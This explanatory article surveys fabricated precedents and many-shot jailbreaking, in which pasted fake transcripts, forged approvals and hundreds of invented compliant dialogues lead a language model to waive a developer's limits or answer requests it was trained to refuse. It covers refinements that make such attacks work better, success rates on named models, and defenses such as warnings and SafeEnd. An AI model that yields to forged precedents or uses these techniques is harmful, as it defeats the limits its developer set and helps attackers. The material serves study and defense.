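# Fabricated precedents and in-context examples as a way to manipulate AI behavior

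## What a fabricated precedent is and why a language model may follow one

A precedent is an earlier decision that someone offers as a reason to decide a later, similar matter the same way. Courts, insurers, customs officers and parents all use precedents. A fabricated precedent is a claimed earlier decision, example or approval that never happened, or that the party named never made. Fabricated precedents can also influence large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models work by continuing the text they receive. If that text includes an invented record of a model agreeing to something, the model reading it can become more likely to agree, sometimes even when its developer has trained it to refuse.

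Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customers and has instructed it to refund no more than $100 on any order. A customer who wants $180 back might paste into the chat a conversation she wrote herself, in which the same assistant waives the limit for somebody else. She might write that a manager approved the waiver yesterday. Or she might point out that a few minutes earlier the assistant really did refund $104 on another of her orders, because the shop had overcharged her $4 for delivery, and argue that the $180 is the same sort of case.

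The main problem with the pasted conversation is authenticity, or whether the earlier decision happened. The problem with the manager's supposed approval is authority, or whether the decision binds the assistant. Even if somebody at the shop did say yes, the assistant has only the customer's word that this person may lift the limit. The $104 refund is real, since it appears a few lines up in the same chat, but its relevance is doubtful because the earlier decision may not resemble the present request. A $4 correction of the shop's own billing error is weak grounds for going $80 over the limit.

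These questions overlap more than the example suggests. The manager may not exist, which is also a problem of authenticity, and even if the assistant really did waive the limit for a stranger in an earlier conversation, it would not be obliged to do so again. A precedent is sound only if it passes all three questions, so a decider who forgets one can go wrong even after answering the other two correctly.

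### Rule, example and holding

A legal definition of precedent suits language models rather well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares AI models with judges, defines a precedent as a previous case that "may be taken as an example or rule for subsequent cases". Caputo takes this definition from the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who borrowed it from the Oxford English Dictionary in 1934. The rule that a case sets for later cases is its holding, and the facts of the case supply the example by showing the rule applied to a concrete situation.

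Caputo warns that a precedent's holding is hard to separate from its facts, and the $104 refund shows why. The holding might be that the assistant corrects the shop's billing errors even when this takes the total past $100, or that it makes exceptions to the limit for customers with a decent reason. The facts fit both, and the assistant never stated which it meant. If the customer gets to state the holding, she can choose the version that mostly settles the argument in her favor.

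A fabricated precedent can work as a rule or as an example. An invented approval works as a rule because it amounts to a general permission attributed to someone. A set of invented dialogues can work purely as examples, without stating any rule, and language models respond strongly to examples.

A precedent is worth forging because it can bind later decisions. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who saw the core of precedent as the requirement that judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. This power has limits even in court. In *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion case, the US Supreme Court majority described adherence to precedent as a norm but not an "inexorable command". Still, anyone who accepts that earlier decisions can override their present judgment gives other people a reason to fabricate such decisions.

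### Hidden commands, honest mistakes and bad comparisons

Several other things can go wrong in the same conversation, and they call for different remedies.

A command hidden in a document differs from a fabricated precedent because it refers to no earlier decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help with an email summarizing it. The article's last line, which the user may never have read, tells the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant has no precedent to authenticate or compare, so it only has to ask who gave the order. The same is true in another of OpenAI's examples, where a customer tells a car dealer's sales bot to disregard its instructions and sell a car for $1. If the customer had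 produced a fake invoice for a $1 car sold last week, the demand would have relied on a fabricated precedent.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, make much the same distinction. They put faked records of an assistant's earlier compliance in one category and commands planted in retrieved web pages in another. The two can overlap, since a web page can contain a forged approval as easily as a command.

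A precedent can also be genuine but record an honest mistake. Suppose the assistant really did waive the limit on Tuesday because it misread an order total. Anyone who checks the transcript's provenance (who produced the record, when, and through which channel) will confirm that it is genuine. Better forgery detection wouldn't help because the decision itself was wrong, and the shop has to correct or disown it.

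It also wouldn't help with the $104 refund, where every fact is true, the earlier decision was probably right, and only the comparison is wrong. To notice this, the assistant has to consider why it granted the first refund and whether that reason applies to the new request.

### What the model has in front of it

A language model draws on two separate sources of information. Its parameters are numbers, often many billions of them, that training has fixed. Its context window holds all the text the model can take into account when it produces a reply. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Windows are now much larger but still limited. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, the software drops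 some of the text, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model can still use.

The model's parameters are the same for every customer and do not change during a conversation. So if the assistant did waive the limit for a stranger yesterday, the parameters contain no record of it. When our customer pastes in her transcript, the model has no memory to compare it with, whereas a human clerk could at least remember never having said that. Unless the shop's software supplies a record, the model cannot verify on its own whether the transcript is authentic.

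The context does carry some information about where each piece of text came from. Every message has a role, a label that marks its source as the system, the developer (here, the shop), the user, the assistant or a tool such as a web browser. The application, not the model, attaches these labels. A conversation that a customer pastes into her own message therefore gets the user label, whatever names she types in front of its lines. The label helps less when the forger is the developer or someone who has gained the developer's access. OpenAI allows developers to send messages that carry the assistant label but that the model never generated.

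OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority and gives assistant messages none of their own. It also says the model should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. Under that rule, the pasted waiver would fail even if it were genuine, which is much stricter than how courts treat their own past decisions. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and described the ranking as "fundamentally unchanged". In the 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

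Part of the reason may be that role labels are only more text. The shop's limit, the customer's claims, any evidence for them and the assistant's supposed earlier replies all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with the labels as a few more tokens in between. Ye and colleagues tested how much the labels matter. They trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model has assigned to each token. They used identical web text under different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. Style outweighed the labels almost completely. The reasoning scored 85% as the model's own under correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabeled as coming from the user. In that last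 case, it scored just 2% as user text.

That case study covers one model, gpt-oss-20b, and its most detailed figures concern reasoning. Ye and colleagues report similar results for other roles. They also found that several models still registered text written in a user's style mostly as user text when it was labeled as tool output. If this holds for assistant text, a model could internally treat an invented dialogue in the assistant's usual style as something the assistant said, even though the label marks it as the customer's.

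*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses a harmless test to isolate the effect of a faked earlier reply. The experimenters give the model a complete mathematics problem, followed by an assistant message they wrote themselves, which reports a checked calculation and a wrong number. The final message asks for the answer. The wrong number is presented as work already done, with no argument for it. Models do notice some insertions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, detected 9 to 35% of insertions that contradicted its usual preferences on trivial matters such as video games, with no false alarms.

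### Why examples pull so hard

Confusion about who is speaking only partly explains why a model may follow a fabricated precedent. A model can also follow an example that it has no reason to attribute to itself, because adapting to examples is one of the most useful things it does. Brown and colleagues named this in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its context without any change to its parameters. Each example is called a demonstration, or shot, and usually pairs a request with a reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that pairs "sea" with "la mer" and "window" with "la fenêtre", then gives "cheese" and leaves a blank, which the model should fill with "fromage". The prompt needs to ask the model only to fill in the blank, not to translate.

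The model had already learned French in training, and the demonstrations only prompted it to use that knowledge. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open in 2020 whether demonstrations ever teach a model something new or only help it recognize a task from training. The answer hardly matters to a forger. A model that has learned from text how an obliging shop assistant talks needs only a sign that it is in that kind of conversation to start waiving refund limits.

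Some of the mathematics behind this is now clearer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the basic building block of these models, an attention layer, which mixes in information from the surrounding text, followed by an ordinary neural network with weights W. Let C be the whole context, Y a set of examples within it, and x the token that the block is processing. They proved that

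T(C, x; W) = T(C without Y, x; W + Δ)

where T is the block's output and Δ is a correction to the weights, calculated from how much the examples change the attention layer's output for x. The block with the examples in view gives exactly the output that a slightly altered block would give without them. The hardware never performs the alteration, and the correction differs from one token to the next, so this is an equivalence and not a hidden training run. But it does give a sense of what a page of invented dialogues can do. While it remains in the context, its effect on each such block is the same as that of a small edit to the weights, and anyone who can type into the chat can make one. Remove the page and the effect is gone, which is why *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls in-context learning "ephemeral".

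Safety training is meant to counteract this. After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further to refuse certain requests. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several messages, lists the usual methods: training on preferences between replies, training on hostile requests that testers have devised, and defenses that run while the model is in use. According to the survey, these methods remain imperfect against attackers who adapt. Caputo describes the aim as preventing harmful output even where it would be the most probable completion of the text. A fabricated precedent works against this aim by making compliance more probable. The reply depends on both the tendency to refuse, which is in the model's parameters, and the invented record of compliance, which is in the context.

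The refund limit is less protected than a refusal to help with a weapon. Training may have taught the model to rank a developer's instructions above a customer's, but the limit itself is only a sentence in the context, followed by pages of waivers the customer invented.

Examples in a prompt can override what a model has stored. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small open models eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, against 51 to 86% when the examples carried a balanced mix of labels. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In one model, Liu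 found the correct answer in the intermediate layers almost every time, but the later layers overrode it, so the examples had kept the model's stored knowledge out of the answer without erasing it.

Most of these models had no chat training, and they were far smaller than commercial ones. In one chat-trained model, the ordinary chat format reduced the gap to 18 percentage points. Safety training also gives a model no particular reason to resist calling a dog a cat. So the experiment is not a basis for predicting what the shop's assistant would do.

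It does suggest that agreement among the examples matters a lot, since randomly assigned labels barely hurt accuracy, an earlier finding that Liu confirms. Mixed evidence can also do harm. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer an arithmetic operation from several true examples and one corrupted one, and conjectures that models encode both rules and can still fail to settle on the right one. A real body of decisions usually contains some refusals and some disagreement, but someone who invents the decisions can make them all agree and add as many as the context window will hold.

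## Many-shot jailbreaking: hundreds of invented dialogues in one prompt

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a single prompt with invented dialogues, sometimes hundreds of them, in which an assistant answers requests it should have refused. The attacker puts the real request at the end.

Researchers already knew that a handful of invented dialogues could sometimes jailbreak a model. Context windows then grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by the following spring, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of a longer research paper. Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it. It thought the method was so simple that someone else would probably find it soon anyway.

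### The 2024 experiments

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in three settings, mostly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The first used requests with obvious potential for harm, such as questions about weapons or disinformation. The second used yes/no questions from a personality test, where the undesirable answers were those of, say, a psychopath. The third tested whether the model would start insulting people after reading invented dialogues in which the assistant answered harmless questions with insults.

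Five dialogues failed on tasks ranging from insults to violent and deceitful content, while 256 worked consistently. On the harmful requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions and the insults, the model almost always showed the bad behavior.

Anil and colleagues used the personality questions to compare models from different developers. About 128 dialogues were enough for Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to adopt the undesirable answers. These models are now outdated, and giving a bad answer on a personality test is a much less serious failure than giving instructions for a weapon, but the result showed that models trained by different companies shared the weakness. Part of the team also repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and a public set of harmful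 requests called HarmBench, where it succeeded more often than any other technique in the comparison.

The dialogues have no value as precedents, since they never happened and would have no authority over the model even if they had. They don't need to share a topic with the final request either. Anil and colleagues found that when the final request was about deception, examples from every other category worked about as well as examples of deception, although examples only about discrimination failed. Most of the other categories they tested showed the same pattern.

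A likely explanation is that the narrow examples fit more than one rule. A hundred dialogues about discrimination could come from an assistant that makes an exception for discrimination or from one that refuses nothing, and only the second would help with deception. Dialogues about weapons, drugs, harassment and discrimination are hard to explain as separate exceptions. The simplest rule that covers them all is that the assistant answers everything, including requests for help with deception. This makes the attack more useful, because the attacker doesn't need any examples of the kind of help she wants. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough set of dialogues might work as a "universal" jailbreak.

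### Who can insert the dialogues

The plain version of the attack relies on the developer's ability to insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, which comes with access through an application programming interface, or API. When Anil and colleagues were writing, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude offered no such option. So the shop's own developer could mount the plain attack on its assistant, as could anyone who had stolen the developer's credentials, but a customer at the chat window could not. (Whether a model should give any weight to a forged assistant message is a question of authority, and a later section deals with it.)

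The customer can still type a long script into her own message and make up labels for the speakers. Anil and colleagues tested something similar by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes affected the attack's initial strength but not how quickly further examples strengthened it, and if anything they seemed to make the attack more effective. As the examples went on, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels also became more like those of the real ones. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely more on style than on the official labels to identify who is speaking.

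Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They simulated a service that strips the genuine role labels out of whatever a user types, which forces the attacker to invent substitutes. Stripping the labels was enough to eliminate the jailbreaks in three of their four datasets. They suspect this was partly because the model was too weak to make sense of the unfamiliar labels. If so, stripping labels would protect a more capable model less.

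### How many examples an attack needs

A count of successes says little about an attack that nearly always fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a given harmful reply, whether or not it ever produced that reply. They reported the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0 when the reply is certain, about 0.7 when its probability is 50% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Lower values mean that the attack is closer to working. Averaged over many requests, the values followed a simple law:

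expected negative log-probability = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of invented dialogues, and the exponent α sets how fast the value falls as n increases. C sets the height of the curve and, when K is zero, equals the value after one dialogue. K is a floor that the value approaches but never crosses. This relationship is a power law. When K is zero, it plots as a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, with α as its steepness and C setting its intercept.

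A made-up example shows why the difference between C and α matters. Suppose K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5, and the attack counts as successful once the value falls to 1, a probability of about 37%. The attacker then needs n = 64 dialogues, because 8/√64 = 1. The table shows what happens if training doubles C or halves α. Its last column assumes 270 tokens per dialogue, roughly the average in a 70,000-token prompt with 256 dialogues.

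| Illustrative case | C | α | Dialogues needed | Approximate prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 17,000 tokens |
| Training doubles C | 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 70,000 tokens |
| Training halves α | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 1.1 million tokens |

With these settings, the number of dialogues needed is C^(1/α). Doubling C multiplies that number by four, which is only a nuisance for the attacker if the context window is large. Halving α instead squares the original number. If α fell to zero, extra dialogues would have no effect.

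Ordinary safety training made the less useful of these two changes. Anil and colleagues found that both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for them, raised the intercept but left the exponent roughly unchanged. They then trained models specifically on harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten dialogues. When they tested the supervised version with attacks of up to 30 dialogues, the intercept had risen again, but the exponent had still barely changed. Anthropic said the training "merely delayed the jailbreak". The model withstands longer attacks, but an attacker can still succeed by adding more dialogues if the context window is large enough.

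Raising the number of dialogues needed may be a good enough defense if the context window is short. That number grows exponentially with the intercept on the logarithmic plot, so enough training could in principle push it beyond any fixed limit. Anil and colleagues doubted that this would last, because an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the dialogues with another jailbreak. Larger models were a further worry because, within the Claude 2.0 family, they learned faster from the examples and so had larger exponents. In the made-up case above, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut the number needed from 64 dialogues to 16.

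A lasting defense would have to lower α or raise K. If K were above 1 in the example, no number of dialogues would reach the threshold. None of the training in the 2024 paper did either. Warning text placed around the prompt worked much better (see the next section).

Ackerman and Panickssery (a co-author of the 2024 paper) later flattened the slope by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. Half of those attacks used invented speaker labels instead of the standard ones. In most of their tests, the slope nearly vanished or even reversed, so more dialogues no longer made the bad reply more likely. The improvement was clearest on insults. After 48 dialogues with an insulting assistant, the original model gave an appropriate answer only 3 or 4% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges scored it. The fine-tuned model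 did so 97 to 100% of the time.

They credit the invented labels for this success, because training without them did not carry over to new attacks. But their prompts stayed within 8,192 tokens, a small part of the 128,000 this model can take, and on one dataset the remaining slope implied that the attack would start working again at roughly 256 dialogues. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the training only delayed the attack again, but it does suggest that the exponent held steady in 2024 partly because of the training data, which developers can change.

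### The same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples?

Anthropic describes many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning. In one sense this is true by definition, but the stronger claim is that the same internal mechanism lets a model learn a translation task from a few word pairs and learn to comply from invented dialogues. If so, a developer could not easily remove the weakness without also damaging an ability users rely on.

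The main evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning is that both follow power laws. Anil and colleagues gave models growing numbers of examples from six harmless datasets, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions, and found the same kind of curve as with the jailbreak. In-context learning would also explain why the attack works better on larger models, since they tend to be better at learning from examples in general.

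This is suggestive, but many different processes produce power laws. Anil and colleagues analyzed a simplified mathematical model and found two distinct mechanisms that each produced such curves. They left it to later work to determine which, if either, operates in real models, and claimed only "some evidence" for a connection. Stronger evidence would come from disabling the components responsible for ordinary learning from examples and checking whether the attack also stopped working.

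Even the choice of a power law is open to question. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a rival from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In their account, the model starts with some prior probability for each kind of text it might be reading, and each example shifts its estimate. With only two possibilities, a compliant assistant and a refusing one, the rule is

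odds of "compliant" after n dialogues = starting odds × r^n

where r is how many times more likely each dialogue would be if the assistant were the compliant kind. (The full law also lets one dialogue count for more or less than a single update.) Suppose, again only for illustration, that the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and r is 2. Ten dialogues bring the odds to roughly even. If safety training then makes compliance another thousand times less likely at the outset, the attacker needs about twenty dialogues instead of ten, which isn't much of a price for so large a change in the model's expectations.

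This account would also explain the topic experiment. Varied examples are evidence that the assistant complies with every request, whereas narrow ones are just as likely to come from an assistant that complies with harmful requests on only one topic.

Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It did about as well as the power law, with average errors of 0.163 and 0.168, a difference that was not statistically significant. A logistic curve with no theoretical basis did slightly better than both. The Bayesian law extrapolated best from the first few examples, but that was on small models trained on artificial data. Since curves with such different assumptions fit almost equally well, a good fit can't show which mechanism is at work. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

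The two accounts do agree about training. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but examples could still bring it back. In the 2024 paper's terms, tuning changed the intercept but not the exponent.

Even if the mechanism is shared, a defense doesn't necessarily damage ordinary learning. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their fine-tuned model on a task it could learn only from examples, which was to turn strings of ones and zeros into the matching strings of "odds" and "evens". It performed as well as the original model, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Apparently a model can learn to follow some examples and disregard others. However, AI judges preferred the original model's style in long, harmless conversations.

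### Length against content

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, May 2025) presents a more basic challenge to the learning account. If a model learns compliance from the dialogues, their content should matter. Kim and colleagues filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material and put a harmful question at the end. The material included harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, the same dialogue repeated many times, ordinary prose, and "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text.

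The harmless dialogues worked as well as the harmful ones or better. In the Llama models they had the higher attack success rate at every length. Mock Latin also matched or beat the harmful dialogues on those models. Packing 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful dialogues into the same number of tokens changed when success began to drop off but otherwise made little difference, and a mixture of topics had no consistent advantage over a single one. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the primary factor. If they are right, an attacker could fill the prompt with any long text, such as a novel, instead of inventing dialogues.

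This seems to go too far. Most of these prompts began with an instruction telling the model to misbehave. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a harmless one, the attacks mostly failed until the context was nearly full. So the filler may have weakened the models' resistance to the bad instruction, and it probably did not persuade them of anything. Weakened resistance is a real vulnerability, but a different one. The tests also used only 50 harmful questions and ran almost entirely on Llama and Qwen models.

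The choice of models matters because Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. A page of harmful dialogues might therefore set off a defense that a page of cooking tips does not. Kim and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning fits this explanation. Before tuning, as the learning account predicts, harmful dialogues made the model more vulnerable and harmless ones did not. After tuning, the model resisted the harmful dialogues better and the harmless ones worse.

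Their result on topic variety has a possible explanation too. They took their dialogues from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. If the tested models had already seen the public material in training, its variety might have given them little new information.

Still, long contexts can weaken refusals even when they contain no invented examples of compliance. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) describes an attack in which all the text around the harmful request is harmless. It succeeded on a Mistral model 54.5% of the time, against 12.5% for many-shot jailbreaking. In the same study, many-shot jailbreaking was highly effective on Google's Gemini Flash, so the relative effects of context length and invented examples seem to vary a great deal between models.

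In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models the same sets of eight bad answers, such as reckless financial advice, either as examples of how an assistant responds or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 broader questions, about half of which had nothing to do with money, danger or health, and counted how often the replies were seriously misaligned. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed below 1% with the documents. With the examples, it was 30 percentage points higher for financial advice and 32 points higher for advice on extreme sports.

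Eight answers make a short prompt, so length is unlikely to explain the effect. Liu and colleagues ran controls with harmless text of the same length and found that the harmful content was necessary for the effect but not sufficient. The question-and-answer format had no effect when a label presented the pairs as bad examples or as somebody else's cases. But when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner, the rate of misaligned replies rose from 4% to 52% for a log of assistant responses and from 0% to 68% for the documents.

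Gemini followed the bad answers when the prompt presented them as precedents, but largely ignored them when it presented them as text to read. The experiment measures a general drift in behavior, not compliance with a specific dangerous request, so it can't directly settle the argument about many-shot jailbreaking. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of about 11 points for financial advice, and several of the other models that Liu and colleagues screened showed none.

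### Making the record more persuasive

The content of the dialogues matters as well as the length of the prompt. In *PANDAS*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) rewrote the dialogues in three ways. They added signs that the invented user was pleased with earlier answers, included invented exchanges in which the assistant first refused and then gave in after a correction, and tuned the mixture of topics to suit the final request. The tuned mixtures favored some topics heavily but still drew on many, which supports Anil and colleagues' claim that variety is valuable.

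With 64 dialogues, these changes raised the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 45 to 74% on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The figures are somewhat generous because Ma and colleagues tried each request three times and counted a success if any attempt worked. The content of the dialogues evidently mattered much less for two other open models of similar size, with the rate rising from 11 to 13% on Qwen 2.5 and from 36 to 41% on GLM-4.

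Adding more dialogues did not always raise the success rate. On Llama, going from 64 to 128 dialogues lowered it from 45% to 42% for the plain attack and from 74% to 58% for the improved one. On GLM-4, the plain attack did about as well with eight dialogues as with 128. Kim and colleagues also found that, with a malicious instruction in place, success peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and recovered only near the maximum length.

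None of this strictly contradicts the power law, which describes the probability of particular replies, not the share of successful attacks. A model can also become less coherent as its context window fills up, and its replies may then be too garbled to help an attacker. Harmless many-shot prompting has similar problems, and *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) calls its reliability and limits "poorly understood". Because of the dips, though, any prediction from the law about how often an attack will succeed at a given length needs to be tested.

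### Results on newer models

Most of these figures come from models that developers have since replaced. Newer models are better at refusing a harmful request sent on its own. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a review of jailbreaking research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that this improvement doesn't make the models robust to deliberate attacks, and call for new tests of the older findings.

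He and Li (2026) provide such a test in *For Research Purpose Only*. They ran the plain many-shot attack and PANDAS, each with 256 dialogues, as baselines for their own method. The ranges in the table cover three scores for each model, two from AI judges on 50 AdvBench requests and one from a third judge on 80 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Plain many-shot attack | PANDAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% |
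| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 36–54% | 16–58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 64–71% | 54–68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0–10% | 0–8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0–5% | 4–5% |

The attack still worked on some models of late 2025 and 2026, but no longer on every developer's. The developer seems to matter more than the release date. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, also scored 0% on the plain attack. The highest scores in the table belong to a model from the company that first published the research and said at the time that it had put mitigations in place. Open models did not do worse than closed ones. The refinements in PANDAS, which had helped a lot on Llama, gave no consistent advantage on these five models.

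The scores don't show what protects the models that resisted. A 0% success rate at 256 dialogues could mean that OpenAI and the others flattened the curve, so that adding more dialogues wouldn't help the attack, or that they raised the starting point enough that the attack would need more than 256 dialogues to succeed, as in the training experiments of 2024. Telling these apart would require measuring the probability of a harmful reply at several different lengths, as Anil and colleagues did.

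## Examples that weaken refusals and examples that restore them

If invented dialogues can weaken a model's refusals, dialogues in which an assistant refuses might strengthen them. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests both. In its in-context attack, a short forerunner of many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker shows the model a few harmful requests with compliant answers, then adds the real request. The in-context defense uses the same format, but the developer supplies the examples, and the assistant in them refuses. The shop could use it by opening every chat with a dialogue or two in which its assistant politely declines to go over the $100 limit.

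In the 2026 journal version of their work, Wei and colleagues reported that both methods worked across several models and datasets, and argued on theoretical grounds that very few examples can shift a model's safety behavior. Safety training seems to have become effective against the short attack fairly early. In 2024, Anil and colleagues concluded that ordinary training was enough to stop the short version, but not the long one.

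A developer can invent the refusals in such a defense just as an attacker can invent the compliance in an attack, but the developer has the authority to decide how its assistant behaves and a customer does not. The model receives both sets of examples as dialogues in the same sequence of tokens, so the attacker's may counteract the developer's.

### Twenty refusals against 205 invented dialogues

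Anil and colleagues tested on Claude 2.0 whether examples of refusals could counteract a many-shot attack. They collected 20 harmful questions that the model had refused and placed them, with the refusals, before attacks of 8 to 205 dialogues. At 205 dialogues, the refusals lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. The model had no way to check that the refusals were real and the attacker's dialogues were fabricated.

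By a simple count, the refusals should have only a small effect. If each one cancels one invented act of compliance, 185 of the 205 remain. The developer could add more refusals, but the attacker could also add more dialogues, and Anil and colleagues considered a defense impractical if it had to grow with the attack.

A written warning did far better. Anil and colleagues placed a paragraph before the attack telling the model that the coming question might be a trick, that it was free to refuse, and that the question might also be harmless. A one-line reminder followed at the very end. With both in place, the success rate at 205 dialogues was 2%, and it stayed low for shorter attacks as well. (The main text gives these figures for requests about deception, while the appendix describes a test across all the harm categories.)

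One explanation is that a warning is an instruction, so it doesn't have to outnumber the examples it counters. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a different setting. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, a few bad examples on a narrow subject led models to misbehave more broadly. Instructing the models to put safety first reduced the effect, and instructing them to follow the context increased it.

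However, the warning also had a better position. The 20 refusals came only at the beginning, up to 205 dialogues before the reply, whereas part of the warning came after everything the attacker had written. The test changed the wording and the position together, so it can't separate their effects. Anil and colleagues also didn't measure how often the warning made the model refuse harmless requests, leaving that to later work.

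Adding examples to protective instructions can strengthen or weaken them. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a few examples made protective prompts up to 4.5% more effective when the prompts assigned the model a role, but up to 21.2% less effective when they described a task.

### One refusal at the end

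Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, directly tested the effect of an example's position. Their defense, SafeEnd, adds a single example after the user's final request. In the example, a user asks how to get around system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. SafeEnd uses the same example for every model and attack.

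The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B under many-shot attacks built from HarmBench requests. An AI judge scored the results. The ten-refusal version is Chen and colleagues' implementation of the in-context defense, and the MUSE method trains the model further on safety data.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% |
| Ten refusals (in-context defense) | 55.0% |
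| One refusal in the middle of the attack | 42.5% |
| Further safety training (MUSE) | 25.0% |
| One refusal at the end (SafeEnd) | 4.2% |

Moving one refusal from the start to the end therefore had much more effect than adding nine others, which makes position a better explanation than count for the weak 2024 result. The result also agrees with *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), which studied prompts that mix different kinds of example and found a strong bias toward the most recent ones.

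The paper is inconsistent about how long these attacks were. The main table gives all its results for 32 dialogues, including success rates of 63.5% against the undefended Llama model and 39.5% against Qwen 2.5 7B. In a later experiment on longer attacks, however, Chen and colleagues report that Llama reached 63.5% at 64 dialogues, and that Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 dialogues to 39.5% at 256, the longest length. Both undefended figures in the main table may therefore come from attacks longer than 32 dialogues. The error could exaggerate SafeEnd's benefit at 32 dialogues, especially for Qwen, but the main result still holds, because attacks against SafeEnd succeeded about 4% of the time or less on both models from 32 dialogues to 256.

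The larger commercial models had less room for improvement. Without a defense, many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests succeeded 10.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With SafeEnd, those rates fell to 4.5% and 4.2%.

The fixed example barely affected harmless use. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8. On XSTest, a collection of safe questions that look dangerous, its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. MUSE, the weaker of the two defenses, raised that rate to 28.0%.

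### Examples as implicit fine-tuning

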